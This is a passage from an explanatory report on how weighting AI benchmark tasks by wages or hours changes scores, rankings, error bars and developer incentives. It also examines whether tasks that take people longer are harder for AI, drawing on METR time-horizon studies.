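The model's score falls even though the model is no worse, because AI has made task A quick for people too, and work that AI can't yet speed up now carries more weight. The 23% time saving among the AI-assisted experts in *Joules-to-GDP* would already lower GDPval's task values noticeably. Designers can keep scores comparable by fixing the date and tools on which the weights are based, but the weights will then gradually stop reflecting the current economy.

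### The price of work after AI does it

Once an AI can do a task for a few cents, competition between AI providers tends to push the task's price towards that cost. The old wage then no longer shows what anyone would pay to have the task done one more time. Suppose a company spends $30 to have an employee check a supplier's invoice for errors, and it checks its 1,000 largest invoices each year. An AI cuts the cost to $0.50 per invoice, and the company now checks all 20,000 of its invoices.

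Multiplying the 20,000 automated hours by the old $30 wage values the work at $600,000. On the 1,000 invoices it already checked, the company saves $29.50 each, or $29,500. Each of the other 19,000 checks was worth less than $30, or the company would have paid for it before. If their values are spread evenly between $0.50 and $30, the company gains $14.75 per check, which brings its total gain to about $310,000. If most of these invoices are small and the checks are worth $2 on average, the total gain is $58,000, less than a tenth of the $600,000.

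The gain from automating a task also depends on timing. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) study US growth with a model that divides production into tasks that either people or machines can do. When machines improve gradually, a firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as the worker. If a two-hour task costs $100 by hand and $100 by machine, the firm has automated $100 of wages but saved nothing. It saves $50 later, when the machine's cost has fallen to $50.

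Jones and Tonetti find that these later gains have been large. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between then and 2023. Gains from AI may be less gradual, since a model can go from failing a task to doing it for $1. A firm that had been paying a person $100 for the task then gains $99 at once. The old wage is close to the firm's gain in this case, but only for work the firm was already paying for.

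### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists often use Hulten's theorem to add up such gains. For a small improvement:

growth in productivity ≈ the task's share of the economy × the fall in its cost

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. If AI cuts costs by 30% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity rises by about 1.5%.

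The theorem offers some support for wage weights, because a task's share of the economy depends partly on what employers pay people to do it. But the share also depends on how often people do the task, and a benchmark usually counts the pay for it only once. In a benchmark with one task of each kind, a $4,500 contract review has 3,000 times the weight of a $1.50 invoice entry. If employers pay for 10,000 such reviews and a billion invoice entries a year, they spend $45 million on the reviews and $1.5 billion on the invoices. The same percentage cut in cost would then matter about 33 times as much for invoice entry as for contract review.

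Acemoglu (2024) applied this method to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Jones and Tonetti report that he expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of his empirical choices, estimated 0.7 points. Anthropic used the same approach and estimated about 1.1 points, or 1.8 points of growth in output per hour of labour. Its researchers weighted the savings on each task by the occupation's share of total US wages multiplied by the share of the occupation's time spent on that task.

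These estimates use the same theorem but differ more than tenfold, so most of the disagreement is about which tasks AI can do and how much it saves. For its figure, Anthropic assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years, and leaves out both the time people spend checking Claude's work after the conversation and any improvement in the models. The Decoder reports that a later Anthropic analysis roughly halved the estimate by accounting for how often Claude succeeds.

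*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu leaves out the most important ways in which AI could affect growth. If AI makes research more productive, for example, productivity growth could double. The objection also applies to salary weights, since a researcher's wage doesn't include the value of discoveries to everyone who later uses them.

### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and it works badly when AI makes one task almost free while others still need people. Suppose a firm's 100 employees each work 40 hours a week, and a report takes one hour to draft and one hour to approve. The firm produces 2,000 reports a week. If an AI drafts the reports at no cost, all the employees can spend their time approving them, and output doubles to 4,000.

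The AI could just as easily write 100,000 drafts. At the old wage of $50 an hour, that would be $5 million of drafting a week, but the firm can still approve only 4,000 reports. The real gain is 2,000 extra reports, which would have cost $200,000 to produce before. The relative value of the two tasks has also changed. Drafting used to be half the cost of a report, and now approval is nearly all of it.

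Jones and Tonetti call tasks like approval weak links. In their model, every task is essential, so unlimited output of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of another. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

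Bayesian Investor disagrees in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), partly because the model assumes a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling a field with a satellite-guided tractor instead of an ox, but not for wholly new tasks. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario the post attributes to Jones, and suggests the difference comes from how general-purpose each side expects AI to be.

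The dispute matters for benchmarks because a task's proper weight depends on whether a firm can redesign its work to avoid a bottleneck. A firm that stops requiring a person to approve routine reports no longer needs the work that the old approval hours and wages measured. But if the firm can't drop that requirement, approval should get much more weight than its old share of the cost.

### Do wages determine which work gets tested?

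All of these problems concern tasks already in a benchmark, but a task that is left out has a weight of zero, however much it pays.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks with US employment and pay. They drew a sample from the larger benchmarks and had a language model match each task to the government's list of occupations. Human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of the matches they checked. Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of US employment by this count, while some well-paid fields hardly appear:

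| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues measured each field's economic value by multiplying its salaries by its number of workers. They conclude that benchmark designers mostly follow "methodological convenience", choosing work that is easy to describe in writing and easy to check. They also acknowledge the argument that programming deserves such heavy testing because software can speed up work in many other fields.

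Counting examples has the same weakness as a plain pass rate, because both give short and long tasks equal weight. Wang and colleagues included nine projects from the Remote Labor Index and 300 tasks from a typical collection of web searches. At the index's average of 29 hours each, the nine projects represent about 260 hours of work. If a web search takes three minutes, the 300 searches represent 15 hours. Weighting the examples by time could therefore change which fields look neglected.

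Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, includes 29 benchmarks and counts an occupational task as covered if at least five benchmark prompts involve it. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, in 208 of 923 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

The map shows more coverage of occupations with a larger wage bill, which is average pay multiplied by the number of workers. This holds even after Mercor accounts for how exposed a task is to AI. Lawyers' tasks are well covered, but those of legal secretaries and court clerks hardly appear, although AI could affect them just as much. Designers looking for large markets can easily overlook a small occupation with middling pay.

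Wang and colleagues find little legal work, while Mercor finds benchmark tasks for five of the seven legal occupations, because the two studies measure different things. A few dozen legal prompts can cover several occupations on Mercor's map and still be a tiny share of all examples. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks per field, to keep software from dominating, and included its own APEX benchmarks, which test corporate law.

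Mercor calls the results provisional because any incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look too low. It also left out benchmarks that the best models have largely solved, which hides some coverage of easier tasks. Mercor supplies expert labour, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps.

Benchmark designers can choose fields without considering pay. *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark from Song's group at Berkeley, uses labour statistics but avoids ranking industries by economic size. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) grouped occupations that use software in similar ways, left out those whose main work isn't digital, and ended up with 55 subfields. Sixteen earlier benchmarks together leave 13 of these subfields untested. This approach keeps small fields from being ignored, but it doesn't show how much each one should count.

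Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose the fields in *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, by where they expect AI companies to earn money. They argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors that can profit from the most capable models. GDPx covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI), but leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

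Expected revenue is a sensible guide for an investor, and it doesn't give a field extra weight just because it employs many people. But it is a forecast of what AI companies can charge, which can be far less than their customers gain. It also favours fields where people already expect AI to do well, so the benchmark can't reveal an unexpected ability in insurance or government work.

When GDPx came out in November 2026, the best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. Giving those two fields ten times the weight to reflect the high salaries of bankers and lawyers would lower every model's score but barely change the ranking.

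## How do the weights change a benchmark's score and ranking?

Dollar weights usually move a model's score by a few percentage points and swap the ranks of models that were already close, but the overall order stays much the same. They also make the score less certain, because it depends more on the expensive tasks. $OneMillion-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, shows both effects because it reports a pass rate and a dollar total for each model. Its models date from early 2026 and newer ones have overtaken them, so their results are used here only to illustrate what weighting does.

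### Near misses earn nothing

A model earns a task's full value if it reaches the 70% pass mark, and otherwise it earns nothing. MiniMax-M2.5 averages 29.5% of the grading points, so partial credit would give it roughly $300,000 of the $1,008,370 available. Because it passes only 4% of the tasks, it earns $37,900, or 3.8% of the available total.

This threshold can matter more than the weights. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both average 55.0% of the grading points, but Claude passes 73 of the 200 Global tasks and GPT-5.4 passes 63. Claude's share of the total value is therefore 10.7 percentage points higher. If tasks earned partial credit and each field were weighted by its share of the value, Claude would lead by only about one percentage point.

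The threshold also explains how Gemini 3.1 Pro can earn more with a lower average score. When it can search the web, its average grading score falls from 47.9% to 44.6%, but its earnings rise from $207,500 to $245,700 because it passes 42 tasks instead of 37. Higher pay in healthcare and law, the two most valuable fields, can't be the main reason, since its grading scores fall in both. Search seems to have lifted some answers over the threshold while making others worse. For example, if two answers go from 65% each to 75% and 45%, their average falls to 60%, but one now earns its full value where neither earned anything before.

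### Which models gain

Healthcare and law make up 40% of the Global tasks and 63% of their value. Natural science makes up 20% of the tasks and less than 8% of the value. A model therefore gains from the weights if its passes are mostly in the first two fields, or if it happens to pass the more expensive tasks within a field. These are some of the results without web search:

| Model | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Value-weighted score | Average value of a passed task |
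|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 36.5% | 43.6% | $6,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 31.5% | 32.8% | $5,300 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 23.0% | 23.5% | $5,100 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 45 | 22.5% | 25.4% | $5,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 32 | 16.0% | 15.4% | $4,800 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | 15.5% | 18.6% | $6,000 |
| Hunyuan 2.0 | 17 | 8.5% | 6.7% | $4,000 |

Claude gains the most from the weighting because the tasks it passes are worth about $6,000 on average, compared with $5,042 for all tasks. Its best field is healthcare, where it earns 68.4% of the grading points, the highest share of any model without search.

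Qwen3.5-Plus passes one task fewer than GPT-5.2 but earns more, $256,000 against $236,600. It may pass more tasks in law, where the average task is worth about $7,700, and fewer in natural science, where the average is $1,907. Qwen's grading score is slightly higher than GPT-5.2's in law and lower in natural science, and the two score almost the same in healthcare. If Qwen passed four more legal tasks and five fewer science tasks than GPT-5.2, it would earn about $21,000 more, close to the actual gap of $19,400. Yang and colleagues report grading scores by field, not passes, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

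The 17 models tested without search form 136 pairs, and the dollar totals reverse the order of only seven. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, is about 0.89. The order changes little because the stronger models tend to be stronger in every field. Hunyuan 2.0 falls furthest, from 13th to 16th.

Even small changes from weighting can change which model ranks first. On the benchmark's Chinese tasks, GPT-5.4 passes 71 and Claude passes 70, but Claude earns 350,300 yuan against GPT-5.4's 339,500. The reversals are larger among the models with web search. Gemini 3 Pro passes seven fewer Global tasks than GPT-5.2 but earns $9,400 more. Kimi K2.5 passes 35 tasks with or without search, but it earns a fifth less with search because it passes a different set of tasks that are worth less.

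### The effective number of tasks

When a few tasks have most of the weight, the other tasks add little information to the score. The effective number of tasks measures how far this has gone:

effective number = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² ÷ (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The effective number of tasks is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If all the weights are equal, it is the actual number of tasks. In an invented benchmark of three tasks worth $15, $240 and $4,500, it is 1.1, so the score depends almost entirely on the $4,500 task, a contract review.

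*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which uses the formula to check weighted evaluations of language models, also gives it in another form:

effective number ÷ n = 1 ÷ (1 + CV²)

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the effective number of tasks is half the actual number.

Weighting each $OneMillion-Bench task by the average value for its field leaves about 160 effective tasks out of 200. The true number must be lower, because values also vary within each field. If the standard deviation within each field were as large as the field's average, the number would be about 80. Nobody outside the project can calculate the true number, because Yang and colleagues released each task's question, topic and grading criteria, but not its hours, wage or value.

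Freelance prices are much more uneven. One project in the Remote Labor Index has 16% of the total value, so weighting by price would reduce the 240 projects to an effective number of only 36, even if all the other priced projects cost the same. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which compares language models using weighted test questions, treats an effective number below half the actual number as a warning sign. Only five of its 120 comparisons fall below that level, but the Remote Labor Index weighted by price would fall far below it.

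Errors in the weights also reduce the effective number of tasks. If 200 tasks truly had equal value, and someone estimated the hours for each with the typical error METR found, the resulting weights would be so uneven that the benchmark would have only about 66 effective tasks.

### What this does to error bars

A benchmark's tasks are normally a sample of the work that its designers care about, and a different sample would have given a different score. For a model with a score of about 44%, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

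- 6.9 percentage points with 200 equally weighted tasks
- 7.7 points with 160 effective tasks
- 10.9 points with 80 effective tasks, or about $110,000 of the value in $OneMillion-Bench

Models attempt the same tasks, so part of this error cancels when we compare two of them. The rest comes from the tasks that only one of them passes. Suppose Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.2 have 30 passes in common. Their results then differ on 31 tasks, and even if each task is given the average value for its field, the standard error of the difference in their earnings is about $31,000. The measured difference is $19,400, so it could easily be luck.

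The formula for the effective number comes from survey research, where statisticians use weights to correct for people who don't respond. Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, point out that the usual approximation works well only when the weights are weakly related to the answers. A benchmark can break this condition. For example, if a model is certain to fail every task above $10,000, those tasks lower its score but add no run-to-run uncertainty. Little and Vartivarian also stress that the approximation leaves out the main benefit of weighting, which is to reduce bias. An equally weighted score can therefore be precise without measuring what the reader wants to know.

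A second source of error is that models don't always do equally well on the same task. Yang and colleagues had several models attempt the Global finance tasks up to 128 times. As the number of attempts grew, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed at least once levelled off near 30%, while the share that each model passed every time fell towards zero. The score from a single run therefore depends partly on luck, and a lucky pass on a $20,000 task raises it ten times as much as one on a $2,000 task.

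*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, runs each task three times to separate the error due to inconsistent answers from the error due to the choice of tasks. More runs reduce the first error but not the second, which only more tasks can reduce.

When the weights are unequal, extra runs should go mainly to the tasks with the most weight. In a simulation of eight equally weighted capabilities, *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) found that measuring one of them four times instead of once lowered the mean squared error by 10%. If that capability had half the total weight and the other seven shared the rest, the reduction would be 66% by the same formula.

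### Other ways to weight the same results

A designer can also weight by time alone, take the logarithm of the task value, or give each field the same total weight. An invented benchmark of five tasks shows how much depends on the choice:

| Task | Field | Hours | Hourly wage | Task value | Passed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule meetings | Administration | 1 | $30 | $30 | Model A |
| Update customer records | Administration | 2 | $30 | $60 | Model A |
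| Transcribe interviews | Administration | 20 | $30 | $600 | Model A |
| Analyse laboratory results | Science | 5 | $60 | $300 | Model B |
| Draft a licence agreement | Law | 10 | $100 | $1,000 | Model B |

| Weighting | Model A | Model B | Effective number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60.0% | 40.0% | 5.0 |
| Time only | 60.5% | 39.5% | 2.7 |
| Time multiplied by wage | 34.7% | 65.3% | 2.7 |
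| Logarithm of value | 52.4% | 47.6% | 4.7 |
| Equal weight per field | 33.3% | 66.7% | 3.9 |

Model A completes more of the tasks and more hours of work, while Model B completes the better-paid work and covers more fields. Both rankings are valid, but for different purposes. A manager who wants to know how many hours of staff time a model could replace needs the second row, and one who wants to know the wage cost of that time needs the third.

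Weighting tasks by the logarithm of their value keeps one large task from deciding the result. The licence agreement is worth 33 times as much as scheduling the meetings but gets only twice the weight. The logarithm also reduces the effect of errors in the hours. The drawback is that the score depends on the currency unit. Model A scores 52.4% with values in dollars, as in the table, but 55.9% with the same values in cents. In hundreds of dollars, the two cheapest tasks would have negative weights. Weighting by the square root of the value also reduces the influence of large tasks, and it gives the same score in any unit. Model A would get 43.5%.

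Giving every field equal weight prevents a field from dominating the score just because its tasks were easy to write. But the score of a field with only one task, as law and science have here, then depends entirely on that task. In $OneMillion-Bench, this scheme would give the same result as the ordinary pass rate, because every field has 40 Global tasks.

### What the weights encourage developers to do

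Developers train models to do well on prominent benchmarks, so weights can influence what future models are good at. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues argue in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) that benchmark designers should take this into account. They adapt an economic theory of how to pay an employee who has several duties. If the employer rewards only some duties, the employee neglects the others.

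In their model, the designer publishes the weights and a developer then decides where to invest. For a single item, the best weight is:

v = x × w ÷ (x + r × s)

Here w is the value to society of better performance on the item, x is how much performance improves for a given investment, s is how noisy the result is, and r is how much the developer dislikes risk. Suppose two items each have w = 100. The first is easy to improve and gives consistent results, with x = 4 and r × s = 1, so its weight is 80. The second is hard to improve and noisy, with x = 1 and r × s = 4, so its weight is 20. A large weight on the second item would mostly expose the developer to risk without improving performance much.

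With many items, the weights also have to account for investments that improve several items at once. The formula then uses matrices:

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

M describes how easily investment improves the items, separately and together, and Σ describes their noise. If the developer doesn't mind risk, r is zero and each item's weight is its value to society. This supports weighting by value to society, but not necessarily by salary.

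When two developers compete and the prize for first place is large enough, r in the formula becomes negative, so it can be better to give noisy items extra weight. The noise makes winning depend less on effort, which discourages the developers from spending more on competing than the improvements are worth.

Haupt and colleagues tested the three ingredients on a standard collection of multiple-choice questions. For value, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. Every mathematics question they compared was worse on both counts than at least one general-knowledge question. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve performance on half the questions. Questions for which pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) was cheapest typically cost 29 times as much to improve.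 If all questions had equal weight, a developer would therefore concentrate on those where fine-tuning is cheapest, regardless of their value.

The evidence is limited. The cost estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters and the noise estimates from models with 410 million, both far smaller than leading models. The survey covers workers but not customers, patients or students. Haupt and colleagues also do not calculate a final set of weights, which would require a figure for how much developers dislike risk.

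In $OneMillion-Bench, passing four more healthcare tasks adds about $32,800 to a model's total, while passing four more natural science tasks adds $7,600. Either improvement raises the pass rate by two points. A developer who cares about the dollar total would choose healthcare even if improving there cost four times as much as improving in natural science. If healthcare tasks are overpriced, as their implied hourly pay suggests they might be, the error affects where developers invest as well as how models rank.

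The results with web search suggest that scores are also easier to raise in some fields than in others. Search raised GPT-5.2's grading score from 29.3% to 60.7% in finance, but only from 50.0% to 54.7% in natural science. A developer would therefore have good reason to work on finance first, even though the average finance task is worth less than the average task in healthcare or law.

The pass mark also creates an incentive to get answers to 70% rather than to improve them further. On an $8,000 task, raising an answer's score from 65% to 70% earns $8,000, and raising it from 70% to 100% earns nothing more, even though the 70% answer might have lost points for recommending a drug that the patient must not take.

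Concentrated weights also give developers more reason to train a model on particular tasks. A developer who obtained the Remote Labor Index's most expensive project could raise a model's score as much by training on it as by training on 35 average projects. Publishing each task's value lets others check the score, but it also shows developers which tasks would raise the score most, so a benchmark that does this should keep some tasks secret.

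### When a single weighted number is enough

A single weighted number makes sense when someone wants to know what share of the cost of a specific body of work comes from jobs a model can do. Suppose a law firm has records of last year's 200 jobs and what each one cost. Each type of job appears as often as it occurred, and the costs all come from the same accounts. The weighted number is then useful even if a few large jobs dominate it, because those jobs also dominate the firm's spending.

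A public benchmark rarely meets these conditions. Its tasks usually don't reflect how often the work occurs, its task values are often based on rough time estimates, and its readers have different questions, so it should report the pass rate first. *UpBench* (2025), which uses past freelance jobs with known payments, does this and treats the dollars a model earns as a secondary result.

Designers who publish a weighted score should also check whether the ranking holds under other reasonable weights, because readers can trust it more if it does. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, combined its nine measures in several different ways, and the same three models always ranked highest. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the same four models led under every scoring rule, but the order of the top three depended on the weights.

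*ABAQUS* (2026), an index of the resources available for different languages, recalculates its scores 1,000 times, each time multiplying each weight by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. A benchmark based on time estimates would need a wider range, because errors in the hours are often larger than that. If one model leads in 950 of the 1,000 recalculations, its position is fairly safe, but if it leads in only 550, the designers should call it a tie.

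Readers need the pass rate, a margin of error, the effective number of tasks and the largest task's share of the weight alongside the weighted score. Results by field show how much each field contributes to a model's dollar total. The most useful addition is the hours, wage and value of each task, because they let readers who disagree with the weights replace them.

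## Are tasks that take people longer also harder for AI?

METR's software tasks take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours, and over that range models fail more often, on average, as tasks get longer. But when two tasks are similar in length or come from different fields, human time doesn't reliably predict which one a model will fail.

If tasks that take people longer were consistently harder for AI, the total hours or dollars of the tasks a model passes would also measure its capability. Suppose every model passed all the tasks up to a certain length and failed all the longer ones. A stronger model would then pass everything a weaker one did and some longer tasks, so models would rank the same way by pass rate, hours or dollars. The weaker the relationship between length and difficulty, the more a high total can come from a few long tasks that happen to suit AI.

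### METR's model

METR's time horizons come from one equation, which Kwa and colleagues set out in their 2025 paper:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) is 50%, a task as long as the time horizon has a predicted success rate of 50%. METR runs a model several times on each task and finds the h and β that best fit its successes and failures.

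Take a model with h = 4 hours and β = 0.8, and use natural logarithms. On a one-hour task:

σ(0.8 × (log 4 − log 1)) = σ(1.11) = 75%

For the 80% time horizon, we need the t that makes the probability 80%. Since σ(1.39) = 80%:

0.8 × (log 4 − log t) = 1.39

log t = log 4 − 1.39 ÷ 0.8 = −0.35

t = 0.71 hours, or about 42 minutes

The 80% time horizon is therefore 5.7 times shorter than the 50% one. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% time horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% ones.

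Length is the only task property in the equation. With β = 0.8, doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by 43%, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues averaged their models' success rates on each task and found that the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in these averages (R² = 0.83). The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of 110 minutes, and time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019.

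The fit is that close partly because the longest task takes about 100,000 times as long as the shortest. Suppose a benchmark covers only a quarter of that range on a logarithmic scale, for example from half an hour to nine hours, with the same slope and scatter. The variance due to length shrinks by a factor of 16 while the rest stays the same, so R² falls to about 0.23. Many benchmarks of professional work have a range closer to this one, so length may be a poor guide to which of their tasks are harder for AI, even if METR's equation is right.

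### A working week

By the spring of 2026, models had become almost too capable for METR's tasks to measure. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses an expanded collection with much longer tasks.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a factor of 3.4 at the rate in the original paper. A week-long horizon is consistent with METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, because going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. However, the two figures come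 from different sets of tasks.

Models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Training probably explains much of the difference. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works best in fields like coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If the same researcher spends one day designing a test and another repairing a program, the two tasks have the same task value, but a model is much more likely to succeed at the repair.

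### Other kinds of work

Time horizons can differ far more between fields than between competing models. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in January 2026 that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which a model works from what appears on a screen, partly because of poor perception. Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

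Suppose a model has a time horizon of 5 hours for software and 5 minutes for visual computer use. With β = 0.8 in both fields, its predicted success on a one-hour task is 78% for software and 12% for visual computer use. A benchmark that weights by hours would count the two tasks equally, so the score would depend largely on how many of each its designers included.

In some fields, the time a task takes people only weakly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks.

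The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), an MIT study that tested 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work from the US government's list of occupational tasks. People with experience of each job rated the results from 1 to 9. A result passed if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without edits.

Models passed 60% of the time, and tasks ten times as long lowered that by only about 6.6 percentage points. In roughly half of the job families, the researchers found no statistically significant decline. To see how flat this is, suppose two models both have a time horizon of 4 hours, but one has a slope of 0.8 and the other has the slope from the MIT study:

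| Human time | Success with β = 0.8 | Success with the MIT slope |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 54% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 46% |
| 40 hours | 14% | 43% |

A time horizon is nearly meaningless when the slope is this flat. Applying METR's definition to the study's overall curve gives a 50% time horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% time horizon of less than 3 seconds.

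Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is even faster than METR's estimate. But because their slope is shallow, a doubling raises the success rate on tasks of a fixed length by only about 2 percentage points. With a slope of β = 0.8, a doubling would raise it from 50% to 64%.

Some of the flatness could come from the method. Workers reported how long the tasks take but were not timed, and errors in their reports make the slope look flatter than it is. Errors as large as the real differences in length would roughly halve the slope, but METR's slope is about seven times as steep, so errors probably don't explain the whole difference. The researchers also used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which it predicted AI would save less than 10% of the time, which may have removed some of the long tasks that are hardest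 for AI.

Other benchmarks give mixed results. Success was lower on longer tasks in Baidu's office benchmark, but not in the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. On SWE-Lancer, success was no lower on higher-priced tasks.

Task length also doesn't reflect how messy the work is. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

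Work inside AI companies is probably even messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those ratios are rough because METR didn't measure the time horizons in the comparison. Naam relies on estimates extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so an error in the conversion would change the ratios. Staff may also give AI some requests that nobody could fulfil, which would lower the internal figures. But even if the conversion were wrong by a factor of five, the gap would still be more than sixfold.

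### Between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, used METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks to check whether the relationship between task length and difficulty is the same at every length. METR's equation assumes a straight-line relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data.

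Their fuller model estimates each task's difficulty from how all the AI models did on it:

difficulty = f(log t) + effect of the task's family + remainder

The function f is the spline. A family is a group of similar tasks, which tend to be hard or easy together. The remainder is how much harder or easier a task is than its length and family predict.

The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A typical 30-minute task in METR's collection is therefore only slightly harder for AI than a typical 2-minute one, although weighting by hours gives it 15 times the weight. Increasing a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is also much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

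Nguyen and Fithian tested their statistical models on task families they had left out of the fitting, and the models predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement comes from AI models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the spline and the straight line give nearly the same predictions, so the flat stretch affects estimates of past progress more than estimates of today's time horizons.

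It also leaves METR's overall trend intact. The statisticians calculated an ability score for each AI model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR fits each model's results across all tasks, so a flat stretch in one part of the range barely affects the model's estimated ability. The error comes when METR converts that ability into minutes.

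Nobody knows what the curve looks like for tasks that take weeks. Nguyen and Fithian's data end at about 30 hours, and they point out that there is no reason to expect the straight line to continue beyond that. If the curve has another flat stretch between 40 and 80 hours, the next doubling will require little improvement. If it is steep there, progress could appear to stall even though models are improving as fast as before.

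### Tasks of equal length

A model can consistently succeed on some tasks near its 50% time horizon and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. In METR's results, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest.

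A user who can check the results and try again will notice the difference. If every task were a coin toss, three attempts would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and assuming a 50% chance on the variable third, the figure is:

1/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 0% + 1/3 × 87.5% = 62.5%

Nguyen and Fithian found the same consistency across METR's data. If each run succeeded independently with the probability METR's equation predicts, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Kwa and colleagues also found that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Some tasks are therefore reliably hard for AI in general, for reasons other than their length.

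This variation matters most when we want a high success rate. In February 2026, Moss argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that variation in difficulty makes METR's 80% time horizons about ten times too long. The argument distinguishes an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty from an 80% success rate across all tasks of the same length. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task of average difficulty. If a third of one-hour tasks are of average difficulty, a third are much easier and a third are much harder, by the same amount on the scale in METR's equation, the model's chances might be 80%, 98% and 25%, respectively. On a one-hour task chosen at random, it would succeed only 68% of the time, because the hard tasks lower the average by more than the easy ones raise it.

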